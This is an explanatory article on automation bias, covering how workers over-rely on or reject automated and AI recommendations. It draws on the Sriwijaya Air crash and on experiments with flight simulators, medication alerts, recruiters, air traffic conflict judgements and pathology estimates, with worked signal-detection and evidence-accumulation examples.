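# How AI recommendations lead workers into wrong decisions

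## What it means for AI advice to mislead a worker

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It can now affect radiologists, recruiters, loan officers, baggage screeners and others who make decisions with a computer's suggestion in front of them. The suggestion is usually right, or the employer would have little reason to keep the system. When it is wrong, workers sometimes accept it and make mistakes they would not have made alone.

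### The terms

A recruiter who ranks applicants by a dashboard's suitability score without ever opening their files shows automation bias, even if every score is sound. This way of deciding does harm only when the system errs. An insurance clerk who refuses a valid claim because the software marked it as fraud makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. A baggage screener who passes a bag containing a knife because the software drew no box around it makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

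Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, such as when a bank officer approves a bad loan because the system recommended it. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* opens with a radiologist who sees nothing of concern in a mammogram where an AI has marked a possible tumour. Overruling the AI would be underreliance if the tumour is there. Raees and Papangelis (2026) define both terms the same way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They call reliance appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

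Researchers can measure overreliance by counting the wrong recommendations workers accept, whereas automation bias is a claim about how a worker reached the decision. A worker may examine a hard case carefully and still accept a wrong recommendation, perhaps because they would have misjudged the case anyway. Strictly, advice misleads a worker only when it is wrong, the worker follows it, and the worker would have judged the case correctly without it. A count of accepted wrong recommendations therefore overstates how many workers the advice misled.

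### From the cockpit to AI advice

The term goes back to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who discussed the problem in a 1996 book chapter, "Human decision makers and automated decision aids: Made for each other?" By then, flight computers handled much of the mental work in a cockpit, from planning fuel-efficient routes to detecting faults. In *Automation*, her final report on a research agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka warned that aids meant to remove human error might create new kinds of error. Her definition of a commission error covers two rather different failures, following a directive without first verifying it against the underlying evidence and following it even with contrary evidence in view.

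The term "automation bias" has since been applied to AI, and its meaning has loosened. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which does not separate the cause from the outcome. The way workers check advice has also changed. A pilot who doubted an engine warning could look at the engine's gauges, but a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan has no instrument that shows whether there is a cancer and has to read the scan again.

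### The Sriwijaya Air crash

Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, gives the example of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737-500 that crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people aboard. According to Spichak, the Indonesian authorities partly blamed the pilots because automation bias kept them from monitoring the aircraft, though the official findings are worded more cautiously.

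Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, published its final report in November 2022, and *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021* summarises it in detail. According to the summary, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, began to pull both thrust levers back during the climb, but friction in the mechanism held the right one in place. The left lever kept moving back to compensate. A monitor should have disconnected the autothrottle as the engines' thrust diverged, but it acted late because it was receiving a faulty reading from the wing. The aircraft, which had begun a right turn on autopilot, rolled level and then to the left.

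The flight recorder times in Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021* show that 83 seconds passed between the left lever's first movement and the top of the climb. The crew apparently did not recognise the problem until an alarm sounded, when the aircraft was banked 37 degrees to the left. The captain then turned the control wheel left, which steepened the roll. KNKT thought he may have believed the aircraft was rolling too far to the right.

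TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) quotes the agency on three cues the pilots had: the engine readings, the lever positions and the roll angle. FlightGlobal adds that the investigators found a 17-second gap between two routine call-outs, which they considered long enough for the crew to go back to watching the flight path. But the position of the control wheel was misleading. The autopilot was holding it to the right as it tried to keep the turn going, and that is where a pilot expects to see the wheel in a right turn.

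One of the six contributing factors KNKT listed was that "automation complacency and confirmation bias might have led to a decrease in active monitoring". Automation complacency is failing to watch a system closely when one believes it is reliable. Confirmation bias is reading evidence as fitting what one already believes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, so Spichak's label has some basis, but it replaces KNKT's terms and drops the "might". The other five factors include the stuck lever, the late disconnection and maintenance that never found the friction. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Prolonged and Unresolved’ Problem*, pilots had reported trouble with the autothrottle 65 times in eight years.

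The crash only partly illustrates misleading advice, because the autothrottle acted rather than recommending anything to the pilots. The pilots' mistake was closest to an omission error, since they missed a problem that no system flagged until very late. No one can say what the same crew would have noticed while flying by hand. FlightGlobal reports that when investigators re-created the flight in simulators, pilots also failed to realise that the levers had split until they saw the engine readings change.

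### How experiments isolate the effect

An experiment provides a comparison that an accident cannot. The researcher takes cases with known answers and gives good advice on most of them but wrong advice on cases chosen beforehand, as in the mammography experiment that Spichak describes. An AI's own errors may fall mostly on hard cases, where people also make mistakes, and then nobody could tell whether the advice or the difficulty of the case caused a mistake. To avoid this, a researcher can give the wrong advice on cases that people judge well on their own.

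The decisions on those cases then need a baseline. Some researchers have a separate group judge the same cases without advice. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the difference in errors is the average effect of the advice, but it does not show which people the advice misled. Others have each person answer alone, see the advice and answer again. A switch from right to wrong then identifies one person misled on one case. But this two-step method has people look at the evidence before the advice arrives, so it will tend to miss those who would otherwise not have looked. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure of this kind, and 20 recruited novices. Much of this literature therefore measures how novices revise an answer, which differs from how a radiologist works through a list of scans with the AI's marks already showing.

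Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do, and the other half had no aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate, so the sensible choice in any conflict was to follow the instruments.

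On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On the six wrong directives, they followed 3.92 on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet their overall score was higher, at 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. By subtraction, the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. The students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They had little at stake, since they took part for course credit in a simulation of only some of the tasks of flying, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. But a simple calculation can reproduce the pattern of a higher total score with more errors where the aid fails.

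### A worked example

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right on 900. Without advice, a worker is right on 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 80% of the cases it gets wrong. With advice, the worker is right on 95% of the 900 cases the AI gets right and 40% of the 100 it gets wrong.

| | Correct where the AI is right (900) | Correct where the AI is wrong (100) | Total correct |
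|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Worker with advice | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

With the advice, the worker makes 95 more correct decisions overall, and a manager who looked only at that total would have reason to be pleased. But on the 100 cases where the advice is wrong, the worker's correct answers fall by half, from 80 to 40. The worker accepts the wrong recommendation in the other 60 cases, which count as overreliance. The worker would have got 20 of the 100 wrong without advice, so the advice accounts for the other 40 errors. The worker also rejects 45 right recommendations, and this underreliance is why the pair makes five fewer correct decisions than the AI alone.

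Aided workers commonly do better than unaided ones but worse than the machine, according to In-Mind, which cites studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. The article concludes that automation bias is no longer the right worry, and that the pressing problem is people who overrule a system that is right. The example supports this if every mistake is equally serious, because the employer would do slightly better without the worker. But employers often keep a person in the process to catch the machine's mistakes, and the worker now catches 40 in 100 of them, down from 80.

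### Sensitivity and response bias

Two workers can accept the same number of wrong recommendations for different reasons. One cannot tell good advice from bad, while the other can tell fairly well but tends to agree anyway. Researchers therefore measure both sensitivity, which is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and response bias, which is how inclined the person is to agree regardless of the advice.

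Signal detection theory, a standard statistical treatment of yes-or-no judgements, puts a number on each. Let H be the share of right recommendations a person agrees with and F the share of wrong ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means no lean either way, and a negative c means a lean towards agreeing with the AI. Without seeing the advice, the worker gives the same answer as the AI in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, so d′ = 1.68 and c = 0. With advice, the worker agrees in 95% and 60% of these cases, so d′ falls to 1.39 and c moves to −0.95. The lean towards agreeing accounts for most of the increase in wrong recommendations accepted. If sensitivity (d′) had stayed at 1.68, a worker who agreed with 95% of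 right advice would have accepted about 48 of 100 wrong recommendations. The worker accepted 60, and the extra 12 reflect a poorer ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Some lean towards the AI's advice is sensible when nine recommendations in ten are right. In the same model, a worker who kept the full sensitivity of 1.68 and chose the lean that produced the most correct decisions would get about 918 cases right, more than the AI alone. That worker would accept about 68 of the 100 wrong recommendations, more than the worker in the example does. So a fall in accuracy on wrong-advice cases does not by itself prove carelessness or poor judgement, and advice can mislead in some cases while helping overall. The calculation changes when some mistakes are more serious than others, as with a missed cancer and a needless second scan.

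There are three competing explanations for the 40 lost answers. Workers may look at less of the evidence and check less of the advice once a recommendation is available. Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role in this explanation. Alternatively, workers may look at everything but weigh each piece of evidence differently because of the advice. Or they may misjudge how much information the advice adds, for instance through correlation neglect, which is treating advice as independent evidence when it rests on information they already have.

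## The explanation that workers look and check less

The first explanation is that wrong advice misleads workers because they do not look at the evidence, which they would judge correctly if they did. A pharmacist who knows that two drugs interact badly may never compare them if the software has already approved the prescription. Some researchers think workers skip the check because other tasks compete for their limited attention. Others think workers save effort when they expect to gain little from checking.

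### How trust leads to fewer checks

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, presents the fullest account based on attention. Psychologists had typically studied complacency and automation bias separately, and the paper proposes one model for both. For example, an insurance clerk might answer the phone while processing claims with an AI that marks suspected fraud. The marks prove right week after week, so she comes to trust them. Her attention shifts to the callers, who need her help, and away from the marks, which seem not to need checking. She opens fewer of the claim files. Some of the marks are wrong, but she has not opened those files, so she never learns of the errors and trusts the marks as much as before.

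In the last step, workers who check less see fewer of the AI's errors, which can lead them to keep checking less. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and a clerk opens one file in five at random and recognises every error in the files she opens. In 100 recommendations, the AI will make about 10 errors and she will find about 2. If she counts the unopened files as correct, the AI will look 98% accurate to her. A more careful clerk would use only the opened files, find 2 errors in 20, and get the correct figure of 90%.

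A clerk who finds an error early, however, has a reason to keep opening files. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it did better than people overall. It also cites a finding that users relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Both results fit the model.

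Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. A clerk whose only task is handling claims should therefore be less prone to it.

### Students who stopped watching the gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a flight simulation in which a joystick task and a set of gauges competed for students' attention. The joystick task ran the whole time and took most of their attention, while the gauges moved in another corner of the screen. When a gauge went into its red zone, a student had 10 seconds to press a button before it returned to normal. The researchers counted a miss only if the student pressed nothing, and not if the student pressed the wrong button, so misses are a fair measure of not looking. Students with the automated aid missed far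 more of the events it failed to announce than students without it did.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. The gap is large and probably not caused by random differences between the two groups of students. The students with the aid had the same gauges as the other group but often did not use them as an independent source of information.

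The experiment gives much stronger evidence that people look less than it does for the earlier steps of the model, which explain why. If attention had moved from the gauges to the joystick, the students with the aid should have kept the aircraft on target better, but Skitka found no significant difference in tracking. Tracking scores varied a lot between students, though, which could hide a small improvement. The students with the aid also didn't report an easier task or less effort. They don't seem to have trusted the aid too much either, since they underrated it in a questionnaire at the end, although they may have trusted it more while they were flying.

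### When a check is worth the effort

The effort account does not need inflated trust or a second task. It treats checking as something a worker pays for, in time and concentration, and will do only when the expected gain is larger than the cost:

(1 − a) × q × L > c

Here a is the worker's estimate of how often the AI is right, so to the worker, 1 − a is the chance that a given recommendation is wrong. q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is what the worker loses if the error goes through, and c is what the worker gives up to check. For simplicity, we assume that checking never leads a worker to reject correct advice.

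In a hypothetical example, a clerk approves invoices that an AI has already marked as payable or not. A check takes 8 minutes and reveals 80% of the AI's errors, and each undetected error leads to 50 minutes of rework for the clerk. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.25 × 0.8 × 50 = 10 minutes of rework, more than the 8 minutes it takes.

| AI accuracy | Average saving from a check | Does the clerk check? | Mistakes left in 1,000 invoices |
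|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 minutes | Yes | 50 |
| 85% | 6 minutes | No | 150 |
| 99% | 0.4 minutes | No | 10 |

The clerk breaks even on checking when the AI is 80% accurate, and stops checking when it is more accurate than that. Replacing a 75% accurate AI with an 85% accurate one therefore triples the number of mistakes. At 99%, the AI makes so few errors that the lack of checking hardly matters. The cut-off is this sharp only because all the invoices are alike. Some real invoices are larger or stranger than others, so the clerk would gradually check fewer of them as the AI improved.

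The clerk in this example has a sensible reason to check less. Checking all 1,000 invoices from the 75% AI takes 8,000 minutes and leaves 2,500 minutes of rework, while accepting everything from the 85% AI leaves only 7,500 minutes of rework. Skipping checks becomes a problem when someone else bears most of the loss. If each mistake also takes up 450 minutes of a supplier's time, a check on the 85% AI prevents an average of 60 minutes of lost time, but the clerk still has no personal reason to check. Medicine and hiring are closer to this second case, since most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on the patient or the applicant.

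### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model in which people have less incentive to make an effort and stay attentive as the AI improves. Because the AI replaces their work where it could have added to it, a better AI can produce a worse combined result. He then hired 181 professional recruiters and had each review 44 résumés.

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes how Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters for a software engineering job to an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, or to no AI. The recruiters knew which kind they had. They had to judge applicants' mathematical ability using data from an international test of adult skills, according to a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024).

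Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did better than those with the 85% accurate AI, the same reversal as in the invoice table. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Recruiters were randomly assigned to an AI, so the more careful ones could not have chosen to be in the same group. The lower accuracy figure could also have helped without making recruiters work harder, because someone who hears that an AI is wrong a quarter of the time should give its pick less weight, even after reading every line of the résumé. The extra time, however, points specifically to greater effort.

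In the invoice example, the 99% AI leaves the fewest mistakes of all. A better AI leads to worse decisions only when it improves enough to discourage people from checking but still makes plenty of errors for them to miss. This is not a reason to buy worse software, and HBS AI Institute notes that Dell'Acqua does not argue for doing so.

### When correcting takes extra work

Finding an error is often only the start of the work. A content moderator who disagrees with the software may have to write a justification, while one who agrees clicks once. If correcting an error costs k, the worker gains only L − k from finding it, and the condition becomes

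(1 − a) × q × (L − k) > c

If a correction takes the invoice clerk 20 minutes, checking the 75% AI saves an average of 6 minutes instead of 10, so the clerk stops checking even the worst of the three systems.

Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. The participants reviewed carbon dioxide emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. In fact, the researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Some participants had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong. As the researchers had predicted in a plan they registered beforehand, this extra work made people less likely to correct the AI and more likely to accept wrong figures.

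The result fits the effort explanation, but it does not show that anyone looked less. A participant could have checked the table, seen that the figure was wrong, and left it to avoid typing a correction. An employer would get the same bad data either way but would need a different remedy, because making checks easier does not help someone who has already found the error.

Another result from the trial is evidence against this explanation. Some participants could earn a bonus for good performance, which raises L and should make checking more worthwhile, but the bonus had no consistent effect. Perhaps it was too small, or perhaps people accept or doubt the AI's recommendations out of habit instead of weighing the effort of checking against the gain in each case.

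Attitudes predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week or more before the task, participants answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. This could reflect the trust step in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, or a higher value of *a* in the inequality. But nobody can assign attitudes at random, and sceptical people may differ in other ways, such as being more careful with tables.

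### What medical students checked

All of these experiments measured checking indirectly, through its results or the time people took. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recorded it directly. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for fictional patients on a simulated system. Each scenario listed three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The system included a standard drug reference and logged which pages each student opened and for how long.

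In some scenarios the software gave no alerts. In others it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and in the rest it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. Every student worked under all three conditions. The researchers had warned them that alerts could be wrong, shown them how to check, and told them to follow the reference whenever it disagreed with an alert.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
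|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page on the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed it after opening the page | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Prescribed it without opening the page | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Prescribed it, all scenarios | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |

When the alerts were wrong, students opened the page that would have helped them avoid the error a third as often as they did with no alerts. They checked less when a medicine had no flag, but opened the page for correctly flagged medicines about as often as they did with no alerts. This pattern supports the explanation for omission errors. It gives less support for commission errors, because students opened the page 48.9% of the time when the software wrongly flagged a safe medicine.

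The participants had no time limit and no task besides the prescriptions. They still checked less, so a competing task is not necessary for checking to fall. The effort account explains this result better. Lyell and colleagues similarly attribute the results to "cognitive misers", people who prefer a quick, adequate answer to a slow, accurate one.

Students opened the page less often when they saw wrong alerts, but this explains only part of the harm. Wrong alerts raised the share of scenarios in which students prescribed the dangerous medicine by 30 points, from 47.1% to 77.1%. If students without alerts had opened the page as rarely as they did with wrong alerts, and the error rates for those who opened it and those who didn't had stayed the same, the share would have risen by only about 7 points, to about 54%. By the same method, if students with wrong alerts had opened the page as often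 as they did without alerts, the share would have been about 12 points lower. Both estimates are rough, because different students chose to open the page in different conditions.

Much of the remaining rise comes from students who never opened the page. With no alerts, 42.5% of them avoided the dangerous medicine anyway, presumably because they knew about it or worked it out from the patient's history. With wrong alerts, only 17.2% did. Students given wrong alerts may well have read the history less closely too, as the explanation would predict, and a log of page views would not record that. But the numbers would look the same if they had read it closely and taken the lack of a warning as evidence that the medicine was safe.

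Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that alerts reduced checking, because the researchers decided which alerts each student saw, but the students decided whether to open a reference page. A conscientious student might open more pages and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. Students who used the reference spent 19.5% of their time on it in scenarios with eight medicines and 33.6% in scenarios with three, yet the longer lists did not increase automation bias errors, which also weakens the causal case. The researchers call this result puzzling and suggest that even the short lists may have been demanding enough to produce the full effect.

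### People who check and still follow

Some students opened the right reference page and still made the wrong decision. Of those who opened the page on a medicine that the software had wrongly flagged, 45.9% still withheld it. Coincidentally, 45.9% of those who opened the page on a dangerous medicine that the software had missed still prescribed it. A pharmacist and one of the researchers had confirmed that the reference gave clear and sufficient information. If people make these errors because they do not look, these students should have decided correctly.

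The usual reply is that a person can open a page and look through it but take in very little, particularly if they believe the matter is settled. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, name inattentive processing of contradictory information as one source of errors with automated aids. On this view, advice leads workers to check less often and to think less during each check, and a log of opened pages records only how often they check.

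The reply is plausible, but it could easily become impossible to refute if everyone who looks and still errs is assumed to have been inattentive. Testing it requires a sign of inattention other than the error itself, and Lyell and colleagues report two. Students who wrongly withheld a flagged medicine had spent 23.6% of their time on the reference, compared with 29.7% for those who made no such error. The gap was smaller for omission errors, at 24.7% compared with 28.4%. Neither gap is very wide, and both sets of averages include time spent anywhere in the reference, not just on the page that mattered.

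The second sign comes from an earlier analysis of the same experiment. Students who made omission errors experienced a lower mental load than those who did not, which is consistent with putting less thought into the task. There was no such difference for commission errors, which made up most of the cases in which students looked and still followed (51, against 17 for omission errors, calculated from the paper's percentages). The reply therefore has independent support mainly for omission errors, the smaller group. Researchers have looked for more direct measures of attention, including frontal brain signals in people who give in to advice and the eye movements of people reading radiographs.

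The problem looks smaller when compared with the scenarios that had no alerts. In those, 35.4% of the students who opened the right page still prescribed the dangerous medicine. No software had misled them, so some must have misread the page or failed to connect it with the patient. The figure with wrong alerts is about 10 percentage points higher, but it comes from only 37 cases, and the difference could easily be chance. For omission errors, then, there is little sign that the software made the page less useful to students who opened it. Commission errors have no such baseline, because a false alert can mislead only someone who has received it.

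Skitka had already described another possibility, that a person may notice and understand the contradicting information but discount it in favour of the automation's recommendation. A student who reads that a medicine is safe and still withholds it could be doing this, perhaps because they think the software has detected something the reference left out. If this is common, reduced checking is an incomplete explanation, because these people did check and the advice changed how they interpreted what they found.

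### What should help if the explanation is right

If workers skip checks because they take too much time or effort, quicker or easier checks should reduce the errors. In the invoice example, cutting a check from 8 minutes to 5 makes it worthwhile to check the AI that is 85% accurate, and the mistakes left in 1,000 invoices fall from 150 to 30. For prescribing, Lyell and colleagues suggest building the relevant reference information into the workflow, so that clinicians see it when and where they need it with little extra work. The annotation trial suggests that correcting the AI should also take no more effort than agreeing with it.

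Reminders should help less, since they don't make checking any easier. Lyell and colleagues report that automation bias has persisted even when systems prompted users to verify. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent it, but that may be too strong. In a study of two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A trained person can check a wrong directive, but has no particular place to look when an alert is missing. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error.

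A system could also make the check compulsory, for instance by blocking a prescription until the doctor has opened the page on that medicine. If all the medical students had opened the page on the missed medicine, and had then done as well as those who opened it by choice, the share who prescribed it would have fallen from 77.1% to 45.9%, roughly the share with no alerts at all. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who have to open a page may read it less carefully than people who want to.

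## The explanation that advice changes how evidence is weighed

Some of the medical students looked up a wrongly flagged medicine and still withheld it. The second explanation is that a worker can look at all the relevant evidence and still decide wrongly, because the advice becomes part of the decision and changes how much the other evidence counts. On this account, the students may have read the page properly. Similarly, a radiologist who would have called a faint shadow harmless might find it harder to dismiss once an AI has marked it. It is sensible to give weight to advice that is usually right, but the advice has the same influence when it is wrong.

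Psychologists have used evidence accumulation models to infer advice's influence on how people weigh evidence from how often they are right and how long they take to answer. This influence cannot be inferred from a log of opened pages, since two people can look at the same evidence and weigh it differently.

### How support builds up to a choice

An evidence accumulation model treats a choice as a race between possible answers. Suppose a baggage screener has to decide whether a dark shape on her screen is a knife. As she looks, support builds up separately for "knife" and "no knife", and she gives whichever answer reaches a set level first. Looking longer averages out some of the noise in what she sees but holds up the queue.

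The accumulation rate is how fast support for an answer grows. A sharp image of a kitchen knife gives "knife" a high rate, and a blurred one seen edge-on gives it a low rate. The starting point is the support an answer has before she looks, which may be above zero for "no knife" if nearly every bag that day was harmless. The decision threshold is the amount of support she requires before choosing. Some time also goes on taking in the image and pressing the key, which modellers call non-decision time. In the simplest version, the time an answer needs is

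T = t₀ + (b − s) / v

where t₀ is the non-decision time, b the threshold, s the starting point and v the accumulation rate. The answer with the smaller T wins. Rates and starting points vary at random from one decision to the next, which is why the same person can get one bag right and a nearly identical bag wrong.

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) summarises which changes to a task affect which quantities. Asking people to be accurate instead of fast raises their thresholds. Making the options easier to tell apart makes support for the correct answer build up faster, and asking for a more elaborate response lengthens non-decision time. If one answer becomes more common, or one kind of mistake has worse consequences, people require less support for one answer than for the other, which has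 the same effect as giving the favoured answer a head start.

### What response times add

A worker may lean towards agreeing with an AI because they start out favouring its answer or because the advice changes how fast support for an answer grows. Signal detection theory can show that the worker leans this way, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, and response times help to separate them.

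If wrong advice slows the build-up of evidence for the right answer, people will give that answer less often and take longer when they do. If the advice instead speeds up the build-up of evidence for the wrong answer, evidence for the right answer will build up at its usual pace. People will still give the right answer less often, mainly because they will choose the wrong one in cases where the right answer would have come slowly. The right answers they still give will therefore come at about the usual speed or slightly sooner.

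A head start for the wrong answer and a higher rate for it are harder to tell apart. A head start is a fixed amount, so it matters most in quick decisions, while the effect of a higher rate grows the longer the person looks. Researchers therefore fit their models to the full distribution of response times, not only the average.

### The same mistake by two routes

In a hypothetical case with no non-decision time or random variation, a worker gives whichever answer's support first reaches a threshold of 1.0. Without advice, support grows at 2.0 per second for the right answer and 1.5 for the wrong one, so the worker answers correctly after half a second. Wrong advice could lead the worker to the wrong answer either by slowing support for the right answer to 1.3 per second or by giving the wrong answer a head start of 0.3.

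| | Threshold | Right answer arrives | Wrong answer arrives | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.0 | 0.50 s | 0.67 s | Right |
| Advice cuts the right answer's rate | 1.0 | 0.77 s | 0.67 s | Wrong |
| Advice gives the wrong answer a head start | 1.0 | 0.50 s | 0.47 s | Wrong |
| Advice cuts the right answer's rate | 2.0 | 1.54 s | 1.33 s | Wrong |
| Advice gives the wrong answer a head start | 2.0 | 1.00 s | 1.13 s | Right |

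At the lower threshold, both kinds of influence produce the same mistake. Doubling the threshold, which makes the worker more cautious, corrects only the mistake caused by the head start. The head start stays at 0.3 however long the worker looks, so any threshold above 1.2 overcomes it. The lower rate reduces the evidence for the right answer by 0.7 for every second of looking, so doubling the threshold increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.10 to 0.21 seconds.

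If the advice cut the right answer's rate only to 1.7, the worker would still answer correctly, but after 0.59 seconds instead of 0.50. Wrong advice can therefore slow people down even when they answer correctly, and an experiment on aircraft found such a delay.

### Judging whether two aircraft will conflict

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 24 psychology students and members of the public did a simplified air traffic control task. Each made 2,400 decisions over two days. Two aircraft appeared at the same altitude on paths that crossed at right angles, and the participant had 8 seconds to judge whether they would come within five nautical miles of each other. In half of the blocks, a label under each aircraft's data recommended "conflict" or "non-conflict".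 The label was right 90% of the time, about as often as the participants were without it.

The researchers matched the aided cases to unaided ones with the same speeds and distances, so they could compare like with like.

| | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the advice was right | 89% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the advice was wrong | 89% | 73% |
| Time for a correct answer where the advice was right | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
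| Time for a correct answer where the advice was wrong | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

Wrong advice led participants to give about 16 fewer correct answers per 100. Skipped checks are an unlikely cause, because both aircraft were in plain view and participants didn't have to open a file or page to see them. If participants had often copied the label without looking, right advice should have made their correct answers quicker, but it did not. When they overruled wrong advice, they took almost half a second longer than they did with no label, so they seem to have been weighing the label against what they saw.

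Strickland and colleagues fitted an accumulation model to the data and found that the advice mainly lowered the rate at which evidence built up for the answer it opposed, so wrong advice held back the right answer. They call this effect inhibition. The advice also raised the rate for the answer it recommended, which they call excitation, but this effect was much smaller. Thresholds hardly changed. A reviewer had suggested that participants might read the label first and give the answer it recommended a head start. The researchers tested a version of the model that allowed for this and found no support for it.

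Inhibition keeps the person involved in the decision, because advice that only holds back one answer cannot produce the other. The participant still needs evidence from the aircraft. Strong excitation could bring the recommended answer to the threshold with little evidence. Strickland and colleagues suggest that participants relied on inhibition because it let them benefit from the aid without depending on it completely.

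The participants had a good reason to avoid depending on it, because in the aided blocks accepting wrong advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting correct advice. The researchers did not tell them the exact ratio but warned that accepting wrong advice would cost substantially more. Few employers pay people this way, and a worker under pressure to finish a queue might use the same label differently.

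Participants who gained more accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. This suggests that a single process produces both the benefit and the harm. An employer therefore could not easily remove the harm by choosing staff who are less open to influence, because they would also benefit less from correct advice.

### When the aid is better than the person

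A follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. Participants treated the weaker aid mainly as an adviser. With the stronger one, they accumulated support for an answer directly from its recommendation, and those who did this more also tended to trust the aid more. As aids improve, workers may therefore draw more of their support for an answer from the recommendation and less from the evidence. They would then need less evidence before answering, which makes the second explanation similar to the first.

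The 2026 guide includes a reanalysis of another experiment, in which participants judged conflicts and in some blocks also had to watch for particular call signs. A model in which advice changed accumulation rates fitted the results much better than one in which it did not. The results were less clear about which rates changed. In the blocks without the extra task, Strickland and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 1.0 for inhibition, which favours neither an effect nor its absence, although a second test pointed towards an effect. The Bayes factor for excitation was 0.43, slightly against an effect. In the blocks with the extra task, the evidence for inhibition was very strong, with a Bayes factor of 547. The evidence that advice changes accumulation rates is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so mainly through inhibition.

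### Anchoring in estimates of tumour cells

Many decisions at work end in a number instead of a choice between two answers, such as the cost of a repair or the value of a house. Here, advice can mislead by anchoring, in which a first value pulls the final estimate towards it. A surveyor who would have valued a house at £300,000 might say £280,000 after seeing a computer's figure of £250,000. A common way to measure the pull is to treat the final estimate F as a weighted average of the person's own estimate I and the advice A:

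F = (1 − w) × I + w × A

A weight w of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The surveyor's weight is 0.4.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured anchoring and automation bias separately in the same set of decisions. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI. About half of the AI's predictions were highly accurate, and the others contained substantial errors. For half of the images in each round, the experts had a 10-second countdown.

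To measure automation bias, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted a case when the expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off, but the AI's estimate and the expert's aided estimate were both on the wrong side. This is close to the strict sense of being misled. To measure anchoring, they estimated how strongly the aided estimates followed the AI's figure and the expert's own earlier one, whether or not anyone crossed the cut-off.

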